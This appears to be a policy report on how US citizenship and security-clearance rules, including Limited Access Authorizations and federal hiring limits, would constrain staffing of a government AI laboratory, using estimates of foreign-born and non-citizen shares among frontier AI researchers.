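# Citizenship and Security Clearance Requirements as Barriers to Staffing a US Government AI Laboratory

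## What a security clearance is and what a government AI laboratory would use it for

A security clearance is a decision by a US federal agency that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information up to a given level. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold one. This rule has little effect on frontier labs, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models, because most of their work is unclassified. The rule would matter a great deal to a government AI laboratory, meaning any arrangement in which the US government owned, ran or closely controlled frontier AI development. Many of the people who now build these models were born abroad, and some have not become citizens.

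No such laboratory exists as of December 2026, so any account of its staffing has to apply rules written for weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and defense contractors to a hypothetical employer.

### Levels of classification

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the three levels of classified information. It was still in force in August 2026, according to a notice from the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies. Clearances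 have the same three levels, and a higher clearance also covers the levels below it. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at Top Secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

Some classified information has access restrictions beyond those of its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, concerns intelligence sources and methods. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes SCI as a designation that gives Top Secret holders access to particular compartments, so it is not a fourth clearance level. A special access program similarly restricts access to an especially sensitive project. Only a few senior officials can create one, ordinarily after finding that the threat to specific information is exceptional and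 that the usual access criteria for its classification level will not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". That limit would suit a team testing a model's usefulness to weapons designers better than the whole staff of a frontier lab.

The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has two further clearances, L and Q, because it handles Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons design and the production of nuclear material. An L corresponds roughly to a Secret clearance and a Q to Top Secret, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, but Restricted Data at the Secret level requires a Q. A person with a recent Top Secret clearance from another agency can usually get a Q without a new investigation.

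According to the same Department of Energy help page, the owners of SCI or special access information can add their own conditions for access. Two common ones are passing a polygraph examination and having no foreign-born relatives. The second would exclude a researcher born in Ohio whose mother was born in India. A help page is weak evidence of how often agencies insist on this, and the general clearance guidelines treat foreign relatives as a factor to weigh, not as grounds for automatic refusal. Still, a laboratory that put its most important work into compartments could lose citizens as well as non-citizens.

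### Eligibility, access and need to know

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. To see a particular document, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their duties require that specific information. A Top Secret clearance alone would not entitle an accountant at a government AI laboratory to look at its training code, or a researcher on one project to read the results of another. Researchers at a company may be used to reading results from other projects.

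People cannot apply for a clearance on their own; a federal agency has to sponsor them for a position that requires one. The government will not request or pay for an investigation until it or one of its contractors has offered the person such a position. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs clearances at its laboratories, also forbids officials to process clearances merely to build a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for unspecified classified work. So a researcher at a frontier lab who has no classified task cannot get cleared now in case the government wants help later. Unless the department amended its order or granted an exemption, a planned laboratory under its authority would have to define the jobs before starting the investigations.

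The clearance process begins with a conditional job offer and sponsorship. The candidate completes a detailed questionnaire, and the agency checks databases on identity, citizenship, credit and criminal history, after which it may grant an interim clearance. An investigator then verifies the answers, searches records and, where the clearance level requires it, interviews the candidate and other people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues. A government employee then adjudicates the case by weighing the findings against 13 guidelines, two of which concern foreign influence and foreign preference. A rejected candidate can appeal within the agency, but courts generally do not review the decision. Those who pass enter continuous vetting, a system of automated checks on matters such as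 foreign travel, suspicious payments and arrests. Continuous vetting has largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years, which DCSA stopped offering at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Cleared contractor staff must still submit a new questionnaire every five years, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). The process often takes months from offer to decision.

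Money is a minor obstacle by comparison. The sponsoring agency normally pays, even for a contractor's employee. The Congressional Research Service put the standard price of the background investigation for a Top Secret clearance at $5,410 in 2023.

### Birthplace, citizenship and immigration status

The difference between "foreign-born", "immigrant" and "foreign national" is decisive for a clearance, though discussions of the AI workforce often use the terms interchangeably. Foreign-born people include naturalized citizens, who are as eligible to apply as anyone born in the United States. ClearanceJobs' *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances*, an advice page from a recruitment site, says the process is the same for both groups, but that naturalized applicants should expect more questions about foreign ties. Non-citizens divide into permanent residents, who hold green cards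 and may stay indefinitely, and people on temporary visas.

| Status | Can hold a clearance | Can take a federal job | Is a US person for export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naturalized citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No (limited access in rare cases) | Limited | Yes |
| Visa holder | No (limited access in rare cases) | Limited | No |

The rare cases in the second column involve a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen with unusual and urgently needed skills see only specified classified information and does not count as a clearance.

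The rules are most confusing for permanent residents. Export-control law, which restricts the release of sensitive technology to foreigners even inside the United States, treats permanent residents as US persons, so an employer can give them controlled technical data on the same terms as citizens. But they normally cannot hold even a Confidential clearance. A frontier lab that used its export-control list of US persons to plan for classified work would therefore overstate how many of its staff could stay.

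Federal employment has citizenship rules separate from those for clearance, and they can rule out a non-citizen before clearance is considered. The *Citizenship* section of the Code of Federal Regulations reserves the competitive service, which covers most federal posts, for citizens and nationals, although the government's personnel office can authorize exceptions. Agencies have more freedom in the excepted service, which consists of posts filled outside the standard competition. Even there, according to a bulletin from the Department of Commerce (2023), a non-citizen's appointment must comply with immigration law, any special restrictions on the hiring agency and a ban in appropriations law on paying certain non-citizens. The ban exempts several groups, including permanent residents seeking citizenship. An archived 2013 help page from USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, also lists some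 refugees, temporary translators and foreign wildland firefighters, and notes that some agencies are exempt altogether. None of these rules apply to a contractor's employees, who are not federal employees.

### Three forms a government AI laboratory could take

How many people would need a clearance depends on what officials classified. Under the 2009 White House order, they can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced, and only if it falls within a listed subject. Several of the listed subjects would fit frontier AI: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, intelligence methods, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The order bars officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

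The most obvious thing for the laboratory to classify is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It might also classify its training methods, since a rival who learned them could build something similar. Intelligence data would arrive already classified. Executive Order 13526 requires people who reproduce, extract or summarize classified material to carry its markings over to the new document. President Obama signed the order years before large language models existed, and it has no provision for a model that has learned from classified text and might repeat it. A cautious security officer would probably classify the weights at the level of the most sensitive data used in training, and everyone who handles them would then need a clearance.

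A federal agency that trained models itself would be the legally simplest kind of government AI laboratory and the one with the strictest requirements for staff. The government would own everything the agency produced, so officials could classify the weights, training methods and internal test results as soon as they could describe the harm from disclosure. If they did, the researchers who train and modify the model would need clearances, as would the engineers who maintain the computing clusters if they could reach the files. People who only sent questions to the finished model might not need clearances, depending on whether officials also classified its outputs. Because the staff would be federal employees, the citizenship rules for federal hiring would also apply, even to people whose work was entirely unclassified.

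Contractor-operated national laboratories are a second possible form. The government owns Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, but contractors run them and employ most of the staff, so the competitive-service rule does not apply to those employees, although the clearance rule still does. The Department of Energy processes contractors for clearances the same way as its own employees and clears only US citizens aged 18 or over. Weapons-related evaluation is the work most likely to need a Q clearance. For example, a competent test of whether a model could help someone design a nuclear device would draw on Restricted Data. Simulation results from the weapons program would need the same protection if researchers trained a model on them. Staff working on materials or climate elsewhere on the site could work without a clearance.

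This form is the closest to something that already exists. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks with no connection to the internet, while much of the surrounding scientific computing happens in less restricted spaces. The arrangement is evidence that a national laboratory can use a frontier model on sensitive work. But because OpenAI, a private company, trained the models, it remains an open question whether a national laboratory could find the staff to develop one.

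In the third form, a private lab would keep its owners and work under classified contracts. This is ordinary practice in the defense industry, where DCSA serves more than 10,000 cleared companies. The government clears the facility, and only employees whose work requires classified information need a personal clearance. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers would not normally meet the condition of government ownership or control. Classification would cover what the contract brought in or produced, such as intelligence data, a version of the model adapted for an agency, or the results of weapons or cyber tests. It could also cover unplanned discoveries. A contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

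The United States has moved some way in this direction. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that requires a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Companies can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order may not be read as creating a compulsory license. Its clearance requirements affect only the few employees who would need to see classified test results. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, argues that the country is not close to formal nationalization and predicts that privately owned labs will come to resemble defense contractors, with classified interfaces and cleared staff.

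Under that forecast, the staffing problem could still vary widely. A company that answers the government's questions through a small cleared office can leave the rest of its workforce as it is. If a contract instead made training the main model classified work, the company would have to clear most of its technical staff or take them off the project, much as a federal agency would, even though its shareholders still owned it.

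## How many frontier AI researchers are foreign-born and how many are not citizens

Several studies using different methods have found that roughly two-thirds of the leading AI researchers working in the United States were born or educated abroad. Officials planning a government AI laboratory would need to know what share of frontier lab staff are not US citizens, but no public source appears to give that figure. Eligibility for a clearance depends on citizenship, whereas the studies record where people were educated, and they mostly cover professors and conference authors.

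### Leading researchers from 2010 to 2021

A widely quoted estimate that 70 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions have a foreign background comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET ranked researchers who wrote AI papers at US institutions between 2010 and 2021 by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The top 100 on each list came to 217 different people. CSET then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles, official biographies and other public pages, and found signs of a foreign background for at least 152 of them. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with nine.

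The category is broader than "foreign-born" because it also includes researchers who attended high school or earned any university degree abroad, so a lifelong American with a master's degree from Oxford would count. But the analysts did not count anyone whose background they could not establish, so they probably missed some immigrants. The data also do not distinguish naturalized citizens from temporary visa holders.

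The 217 were probably older and more academic than the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities during the period, and most were late in their careers or had retired. CSET thought most of the immigrants among them had arrived before 2010, so many would have had time to become citizens. The citation ranking is the most useful for judging companies, because 61 of the 100 people on it worked in industry. Sixty-nine of the 100 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, compared with 71 on the publication list and 77 on the h-index list. Companies therefore seem to have relied on foreign talent about as heavily as universities did.

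Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on screening lab employees, dates the 70 percent figure to July 2023, but the underlying data are older. The latest papers are from 2021, and CSET checked where people worked in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Conference authors

Other studies sample researchers who published at NeurIPS, a large and selective machine-learning conference that accepted about 22 percent of submissions in 2019 and 26 percent in 2022. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute, sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and repeated the study for 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The Economist later applied the same method to 600 randomly selected papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

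All three rounds assign each researcher to the country of their first university degree. The breakdowns for authors working at US institutions come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) for 2019 and Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* for 2022.

| Conference | First degree in the US | First degree in China | Elsewhere or unknown | Source |
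|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 31% | 27% | 42% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 37% | 38% | 25% | Asia Business Daily |
| NeurIPS 2025 | about 35% | about 35% | about 30% | The Economist |

By this measure, between 63 and 69 percent of authors at US institutions came from abroad, which is close to CSET's result. The small changes in the American share may be due to sampling error. About 400 people in the 2019 sample worked at US institutions, so each percentage for that year has a sampling error of four or five points in either direction. The rise in the Chinese share between 2019 and 2022 is too large to be due to sampling error.

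Several larger published percentages describe a different population. MacroPolo's finding that China produced 47 percent of top-tier researchers in 2022 covers authors worldwide, including those who never left China. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025) puts the share of elite AI researchers with foreign first degrees at about 72 percent but does not specify whether all of them work in the United States.

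Sheehan and Zhuang call a first degree a "rough proxy" for origin, and it can mislead in both directions. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core technology team for OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up and finished high school in China, but the method would count him as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley. It would also count an American who went to college in Toronto as Canadian.

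In the first edition of its tracker, MacroPolo (2020) described 53 percent of top-tier researchers worldwide as "immigrants or foreign nationals" because they worked outside the country where they earned their first degree. This label can be confusing, because some of those working in the United States would have been US citizens by then, and so eligible for a clearance.

Conference authors also differ from lab staff. The Economist points out that leading American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, while Chinese researchers may have stronger career reasons to present at NeurIPS. The sample omits lab employees who keep their training methods confidential and most of the engineers who run computing clusters, but may well include professors with no interest in joining a lab.

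A later web page labeled Version 3.0 of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* is best ignored. It puts the share of China-educated researchers who work in the United States at 72 percent and the share who work in China at 11 percent. MacroPolo had already announced, when it closed, that it would publish nothing new on its site. The page also gives 16 percent as the share who worked in China in 2019, while the real tracker found 37 percent at Chinese institutions. Its 11 percent figure is far below The Economist's figure of 68 percent who stayed in China in 2025. Just Security's article repeats the 72 percent figure and attributes it to MacroPolo.

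### Whether Chinese researchers stayed

In December 2025, Sheehan, who had worked on the first tracker, and Zhuang re-examined its data for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The 2019 sample contained 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those at companies worked for seven large technology firms, including Google and Meta, which both train frontier models.

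The study is good evidence that this group settled in the United States. Many of them have had at least six years to obtain permanent residence and perhaps citizenship, but Sheehan and Zhuang did not record who had done so. The study also leaves out everyone who arrived after 2019. Those people are the least likely to be citizens, and a company that has grown quickly since then may employ many of them.

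### Evidence from the labs themselves

A few partial staff lists have become public. Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining Meta's Superintelligence Lab when he unveiled it in June 2025. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. Eleven star recruits are not a representative sample of a whole lab, and the reporting does not include how many had become citizens. According to a leaked list cited by The Economist, half of the new lab's researchers were from China.

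The Economist also examined 483 people credited with contributing to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half of the 35 percent it found among NeurIPS authors at US institutions, even though it counted any Chinese degree for the GPT-5 group and only first degrees for the NeurIPS authors. Part of the gap probably comes from the marketing, design and leadership staff on the GPT-5 list. The count also misses people like Wang, who grew up in China and took his first degree elsewhere. Still, the list reflects a lab's staff much more closely than a conference program does, and it suggests that conference data overstate the Chinese share of lab staff. The analysis gives no total for foreign staff from all countries.

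Kraus writes that OpenAI's original research team had nine members, some of whom had lived for years in Canada, Israel, Hong Kong or one of three European countries. He infers that a majority were immigrants. He also notes that roughly 70 percent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born outside the United States. That figure is based on actual birthplace and covers the local labor market from which several frontier labs recruit, but most of these workers are not AI researchers.

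Studies of company founders produce similar percentages, but they measure the share of companies with at least one immigrant founder, not the share of researchers who are foreign-born. The Institute for Progress' *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) found at least one immigrant founder at 25 of the 42 US companies (60 percent) on that year's Forbes list of 50 promising AI startups. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and Immigrants* (2023), which relied partly on interviews, found one at 65 percent of the 43 US companies on the 2023 list. CSET's figure for the 2019 list was 66 percent.

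These figures are shares of companies with at least one immigrant founder. If every company had three founders and each founder had a one-in-four chance of being an immigrant, about 58 percent of companies would have at least one. The founder studies are therefore compatible with immigrants being a minority of founders. Anthropic, which has seven co-founders, would count because Jack Clark was born in the United Kingdom, even if the other six came from the United States.

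### Visa filings and Anthropic's prospectus

Visa records come closer to measuring citizenship, because everyone who holds an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, is a non-citizen. Before petitioning for one, an employer must have the Labor Department certify an application describing the job. The department publishes these applications by company. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports Business Insider's counts from this data. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 to 59 and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. Google's fell by 64 percent over the same period, as the company continued laying off workers.

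The increases show that both labs were trying to employ more non-citizens, but they cannot be used to calculate what share of staff are non-citizens. An employer may file several applications for the same employee. The chipmaker Nvidia's total, for example, includes promoted and transferring workers as well as new ones, according to *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026). A single application can also cover several positions. Nationally, employers submitted 426,659 applications covering 844,209 positions in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026). Even after an application is certified, the worker may never receive a visa.

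The filings also leave out many non-citizens. Permanent residents do not need an H-1B, some researchers hold an O-1 (the visa for people of extraordinary ability), and recent graduates can work for a time on their student visas. Munis reports that companies responded to a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions by applying for other visas or hiring people who already held an H-1B. A change in the number of filings may therefore reflect the fee as much as a change in the make-up of the workforce.

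At the largest companies, the filings are mostly for jobs outside research. Metz and Tan report that Meta received approvals for about 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) covers filings for new employment at Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple over nine months of fiscal 2025. About 60 percent were for software developers and 6 percent were for computer and information research scientists. The developer category may include people who build AI systems, so the job titles do not give an accurate count of AI staff either.

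Estimates of the H-1B share of the whole industry depend on who counts as an AI worker. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, estimates that H-1B workers make up 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce. It took the share of approved applications that were for AI jobs, applied it to the 85,000 visas available each year under the cap from 2020 to 2025, and assumed that each worker stays for six years. The result depends heavily on the size of the workforce, for which the group cites counts from about 40,000 to 285,000. Roughly a thousand new H-1B workers a year, for example, would add up to 6,000 over six years, which is 15 percent of the lowest count and 2 percent of the highest. The estimate omits university researchers, permanent residents and people on other visas, so it is far below the total non-citizen share. It is also an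 average across thousands of employers, and frontier labs may hire far more H-1B workers than the average company does.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could have produced better information, because it required the company to describe its risks. Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, that changes in immigration policy "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) describes another warning, that officials who disliked the company's political positions might retaliate through immigration measures against its personnel or unfavorable treatment in security clearances. EconoTimes reports that no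 workforce figure accompanies that warning, and neither article mentions a count of employees on visas anywhere in the filing.

Just Security wrote earlier in 2026 that company-level figures are not public. The labs hold the necessary records, since US employers must document each new employee's citizenship or permission to work. When the Commerce Department briefly restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had to cut off access for its own employees who were foreign persons, the export-control term for people who are not citizens, permanent residents, or protected refugees or asylees. This confirms that Anthropic employs foreign persons, but not how many.

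### From birthplace to citizenship

The best citizenship data concern people entering the field. Non-citizens made up nearly half of AI-relevant doctoral graduates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). Kraus writes that they earn the majority of doctorates in AI-related fields. An earlier CSET study found that international students made up two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs. These sources probably define AI-related fields differently, and CSET's figure also includes master's students. US universities were graduating about 44,000 international students a year with master's degrees in these fields and only about 3,000 with doctorates. The doctoral figures are therefore a better guide to the citizenship of a lab's researchers, while CSET's broader figure is more useful for its engineers.

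Graduation statistics don't record how many foreign-born graduates later become citizens. In survey data that CSET cites, about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once eligible. This figure is a weak guide to how many have naturalized, because it covers only plans to apply and includes people who may want only permanent residence.

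Suppose that 65 percent of a lab's researchers were born abroad, in line with the conference data. The non-citizen share depends on how many of those immigrants have naturalized. In principle it could be anywhere from zero to 65 percent, though the visa filings show that it is above zero. If 60 percent of the immigrants had naturalized, 26 percent of the lab's researchers would be non-citizens. If only 20 percent had, 52 percent would be. Both naturalization rates are hypothetical, but they illustrate how two labs with the same number of foreign-born researchers could differ by a factor of two in the number who are barred from a clearance.

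National Science Foundation surveys are a natural source for estimating the share of foreign-born researchers who have become citizens, because they ask people with US doctorates in science and engineering about both birthplace and current citizenship. The share in these surveys is probably an upper limit for a frontier lab that hires mainly recent graduates, since the respondents include people who graduated decades ago and have had ample time to naturalize. The survey of doctorate holders also excludes engineers without doctorates and researchers who earned theirs abroad. Researchers who came to the United States only to take a job at a lab are especially unlikely to be citizens yet.

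The non-citizen share is likely to be higher among younger researchers. A permanent resident normally has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and many graduates need years to get permanent residence. Someone who finished a doctorate on a student visa in 2023 is very unlikely to be a citizen by December 2026. Even allowing for some who have left the country, the non-citizen share among recent US doctorate holders is probably still not far below the half or so recorded at graduation. It should be much lower in a group like CSET's 217, most of whom were over 45. Frontier labs employ both recent graduates and older researchers, in proportions that outsiders do not know.

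The available figures also do not separate permanent residents from people on temporary visas. The distinction would matter little to a laboratory that classified all its work. A laboratory subject only to export controls might need licenses for the visa holders, but would not need them for permanent residents.

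## The citizenship requirement for classified work and its exceptions

Only US citizens may see classified information, but officials can make exceptions. The usual exception gives a non-citizen access only to particular information, at Secret level or below, that the United States would be willing to release to that person's own country. This gives British researchers a realistic chance of an exception and Chinese researchers almost none.

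### The rule for clearances

Section 3.1 of President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) limits eligibility for access to classified information to US citizens whose background the government has investigated and whose history "affirmatively indicates" loyalty, trustworthiness and sound judgment. Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The same section bars discrimination by national origin, so an agency may not refuse someone merely for having been born abroad. The order still governed clearances in August 2026, when the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) listed it among the authorities on access to classified information.

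Clinton defined "employee" broadly enough to include consultants, grant recipients, and the staff of contractors and subcontractors, so a private lab working under a classified contract could not avoid the rule by keeping its researchers on its own payroll. The detailed industrial security rules for such companies, in 32 CFR 117.10, require contractors to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access. A manager who expected part of a training project to become classified would therefore have a reason to staff it with citizens from the start.

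The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) governs access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The heads of intelligence agencies can relax most of its standards, including the one on relatives whom a foreign power might threaten, if they judge the risk manageable. But only the Director of National Intelligence or a designee can relax the citizenship standard, and only on the basis of a letter showing a compelling need.

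The Department of Energy also makes exceptions to its citizens-only rule for L and Q clearances, but those exceptions never cover Restricted Data. A non-citizen therefore could not join a team that used such data to test a model.

### The separate limits on federal hiring

The citizenship rules for federal employees have a separate legal basis. President Ford's *Executive Order 11935* (1976) reserved the competitive service for citizens and nationals. The Supreme Court had just ruled against a similar ban that the Civil Service Commission had adopted on its own authority, as Ford explained in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House* (1976). CustomsMobile's *5 CFR 7.3*, a January 2026 copy of the regulation, contains his rule almost word for word. The government's personnel office can approve exceptions only for temporary appointments and in specific cases where the efficiency of the service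 requires them.

Such an exception does not lift the appropriations ban on paying certain non-citizens. *Employment of Noncitizens*, a page the personnel office had online in 2004, describes the ban as annual. The ban's wording and list of exempt groups can therefore change, so a laboratory would have to check the law for the year in which it hired.

Neither limit appears to apply to contractor-operated laboratories, because Ford's order concerns federal appointments and the pay ban concerns people on the federal payroll. The clearance rule still applies to their staff, through both Clinton's definition of an employee and the contract itself. Even the prime contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, includes the Energy Department's personnel security order in its attached list of directives.

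Contractors have a considerable advantage over federal agencies in hiring noncitizens for the unclassified part of an AI program. A contractor could hire a Canadian on a work visa to write unclassified training software, subject to the separate rules on foreign nationals' access to the site. To hire the same person for a competitive-service post, a federal agency would need an exception from the Office of Personnel Management and a reading of the pay ban that allowed the hire.

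### How a Limited Access Authorization works

The main exception to the clearance rule is the Limited Access Authorization (LAA). It is based on section 2.6 of Executive Order 12968, which lets an agency give a non-citizen with "special expertise" limited access for a specific program, project or contract if there are compelling reasons related to the agency's mission.

The industrial security rule sets a harder test. The person's skills must be "unique or unusual", a specific government contract must need them urgently, and there must be no "cleared or clearable" citizen readily available. Because the rule counts "clearable" citizens, a company could not justify an LAA by showing that none of its qualified citizens had a clearance yet, if one of them could get it in reasonable time. A lab could probably meet the test for someone who had invented a training technique, but it would have more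 trouble with a competent software engineer, even if it had been trying to fill the job for months.

The employer prepares the request, since the researcher cannot apply. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the program executive officer or an equivalent official responsible for the contract must endorse it. At an Energy Department laboratory, the contractor's most senior cleared manager and the head of the relevant program office must both approve the request, and the contractor must describe its efforts to find a citizen. The researcher also cannot represent a foreign government or other entity, according to a Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025). That would exclude a scientist on loan from a British ministry, who would need a government-to-government arrangement instead.

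Before applying, the employer must obtain either an authorized official's written decision that the information may be disclosed or an export license approved by the State Department. This step is usually decisive. Under section 2.6, a non-citizen cannot see information at a higher level than the US government has found releasable to the person's current country of citizenship, so the official is assessing that country's government more than the individual.

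The employer must also have an approved technology control plan, which sets out how it will keep the person away from everything outside the authorization. An earlier version of the procedure, DCSA's 2020 *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*, required employers to describe details such as where the containers of classified material stood in relation to the foreign national and how they would reassess the person's trustworthiness each year. In an AI lab, the employer would restrict access mostly through file permissions on the computing cluster and in the code repository.

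Once DCSA approves the application, the researcher fills in the standard clearance questionnaire and undergoes the same investigation as for a Top Secret clearance, although an LAA gives access only up to Secret. Investigators must be able to examine the person's previous ten years, which depends on foreign records and witnesses if the person spent part of that time abroad. A citizen can often start work on temporary eligibility for up to a year while the investigation continues, but a non-citizen has to wait for the result.

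The Energy Department's version has more stages. Security staff first interview the candidate about contacts abroad, use of foreign citizenship, and any personal or family links to foreign governments or state-owned companies. They may then request a counterintelligence assessment, which can end the process before a background investigation begins. The department's director of personnel security makes the final decision. The program office must justify the authorization again every year. If it is revoked, the holder cannot use the department's normal review procedure to challenge the decision.

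Even a successful applicant remains shut out of a good deal. Under the industrial security rule, an LAA does not cover:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, a related nuclear category
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as material on protecting classified networks
- information that officials have not found releasable to the person's country, or whose foreign disclosure they have prohibited in whole or in part
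- information that another government supplied, either as classified material or in confidence
- NATO information, unless the person is a citizen of a member state, has a NATO clearance certificate from home and is working on a specific NATO contract

The Energy Department also bars holders of a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) from special access programs. An LAA ends with the project it was approved for, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) treats any access beyond its scope as a compromise of classified information.

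No public count of LAAs in force appears to exist, and DCSA's account of the procedure does not include one. The rules describe the cases as rare, and recipients at the Energy Department have generally been world-class scientists. A lab with 500 researchers, 26 percent of them non-citizens (the lower of the two hypothetical shares in the previous section), would need 130 authorizations. Each would require its own disclosure decision, endorsement and investigation, and the lab would have to argue each time that the person's skills were unusual and that no citizen could do the job.

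### A British and a Chinese researcher with the same skill

Suppose a private lab is training a model under a Defense Department contract, and the department has classified the training methods as Secret. Two of the lab's researchers, one British and one Chinese, know how to keep very large training runs from failing. Both are permanent residents who have lived in the United States for 12 years, and the lab cannot find a citizen with the same skill.

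The lab could make the same case for the British and Chinese researchers on need and expertise, and investigators could cover ten years of both lives without leaving the country. The applications would differ at the disclosure decision. For the British researcher, an official would have to conclude that the United Kingdom could receive the methods. That is plausible because the two countries already share military and intelligence secrets, but the United States might want to keep an especially valuable method even from its allies. For the Chinese researcher, an official would have to conclude that the methods could go to China, which is probably the country the classification was meant to keep them from. A spotless record would not help the Chinese researcher, nor would asking for Confidential access instead of Secret.

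| Information | British researcher | Chinese researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Secret methods releasable to the UK but not to China | Yes, with an LAA | No |
| Secret methods closed to all foreign nationals | No | No |
| Top Secret model weights | No | No |
| SCI used as training data | Only by exception from the Director of National Intelligence | Only by exception from the Director of National Intelligence |
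| Restricted Data used to test the model | No | No |

The British researcher's access might still be of limited use. Someone who fixes failing training runs normally needs to inspect the model while it trains. If the department had classified the weights as Top Secret, this researcher could read about and advise on the methods but could not access the model.

Small changes to the example could change the outcome. If both researchers had arrived only five years ago, investigators would have to examine five years of each researcher's life abroad. British authorities would probably cooperate, but Chinese authorities almost certainly would not. If the Chinese researcher had become a Canadian citizen and given up Chinese nationality, the disclosure decision would concern Canada, because the test depends on current citizenship, not birthplace. If the same researcher had become an American citizen,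 the lab could request an ordinary clearance instead of an LAA, and officials would weigh any remaining ties to China.

A British researcher with a clearance from the British government might have another way to get access at an Energy Department laboratory. The department's personnel security order allows access based on a security assurance from the foreign government instead of an LAA. In August 2026 the department canceled the older order that set out how such assurances work. Its replacement requires classified visits by foreign nationals to follow the governing international agreements, so this route probably still exists, though the procedure may have changed.

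### What the president could change and what needs Congress

The president could rewrite most of the citizenship rule without Congress. In 1994 Congress directed the president to establish procedures for access to classified information "by Executive order or regulation", according to the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), and Clinton issued his order the following year. A later president could amend it to make permanent residents eligible, or to drop the condition that information be releasable to the person's country. The industrial security rule and the intelligence directive would then need matching revisions, which executive agencies could make. The president could also amend Ford's restriction on the competitive service, which is another executive order.

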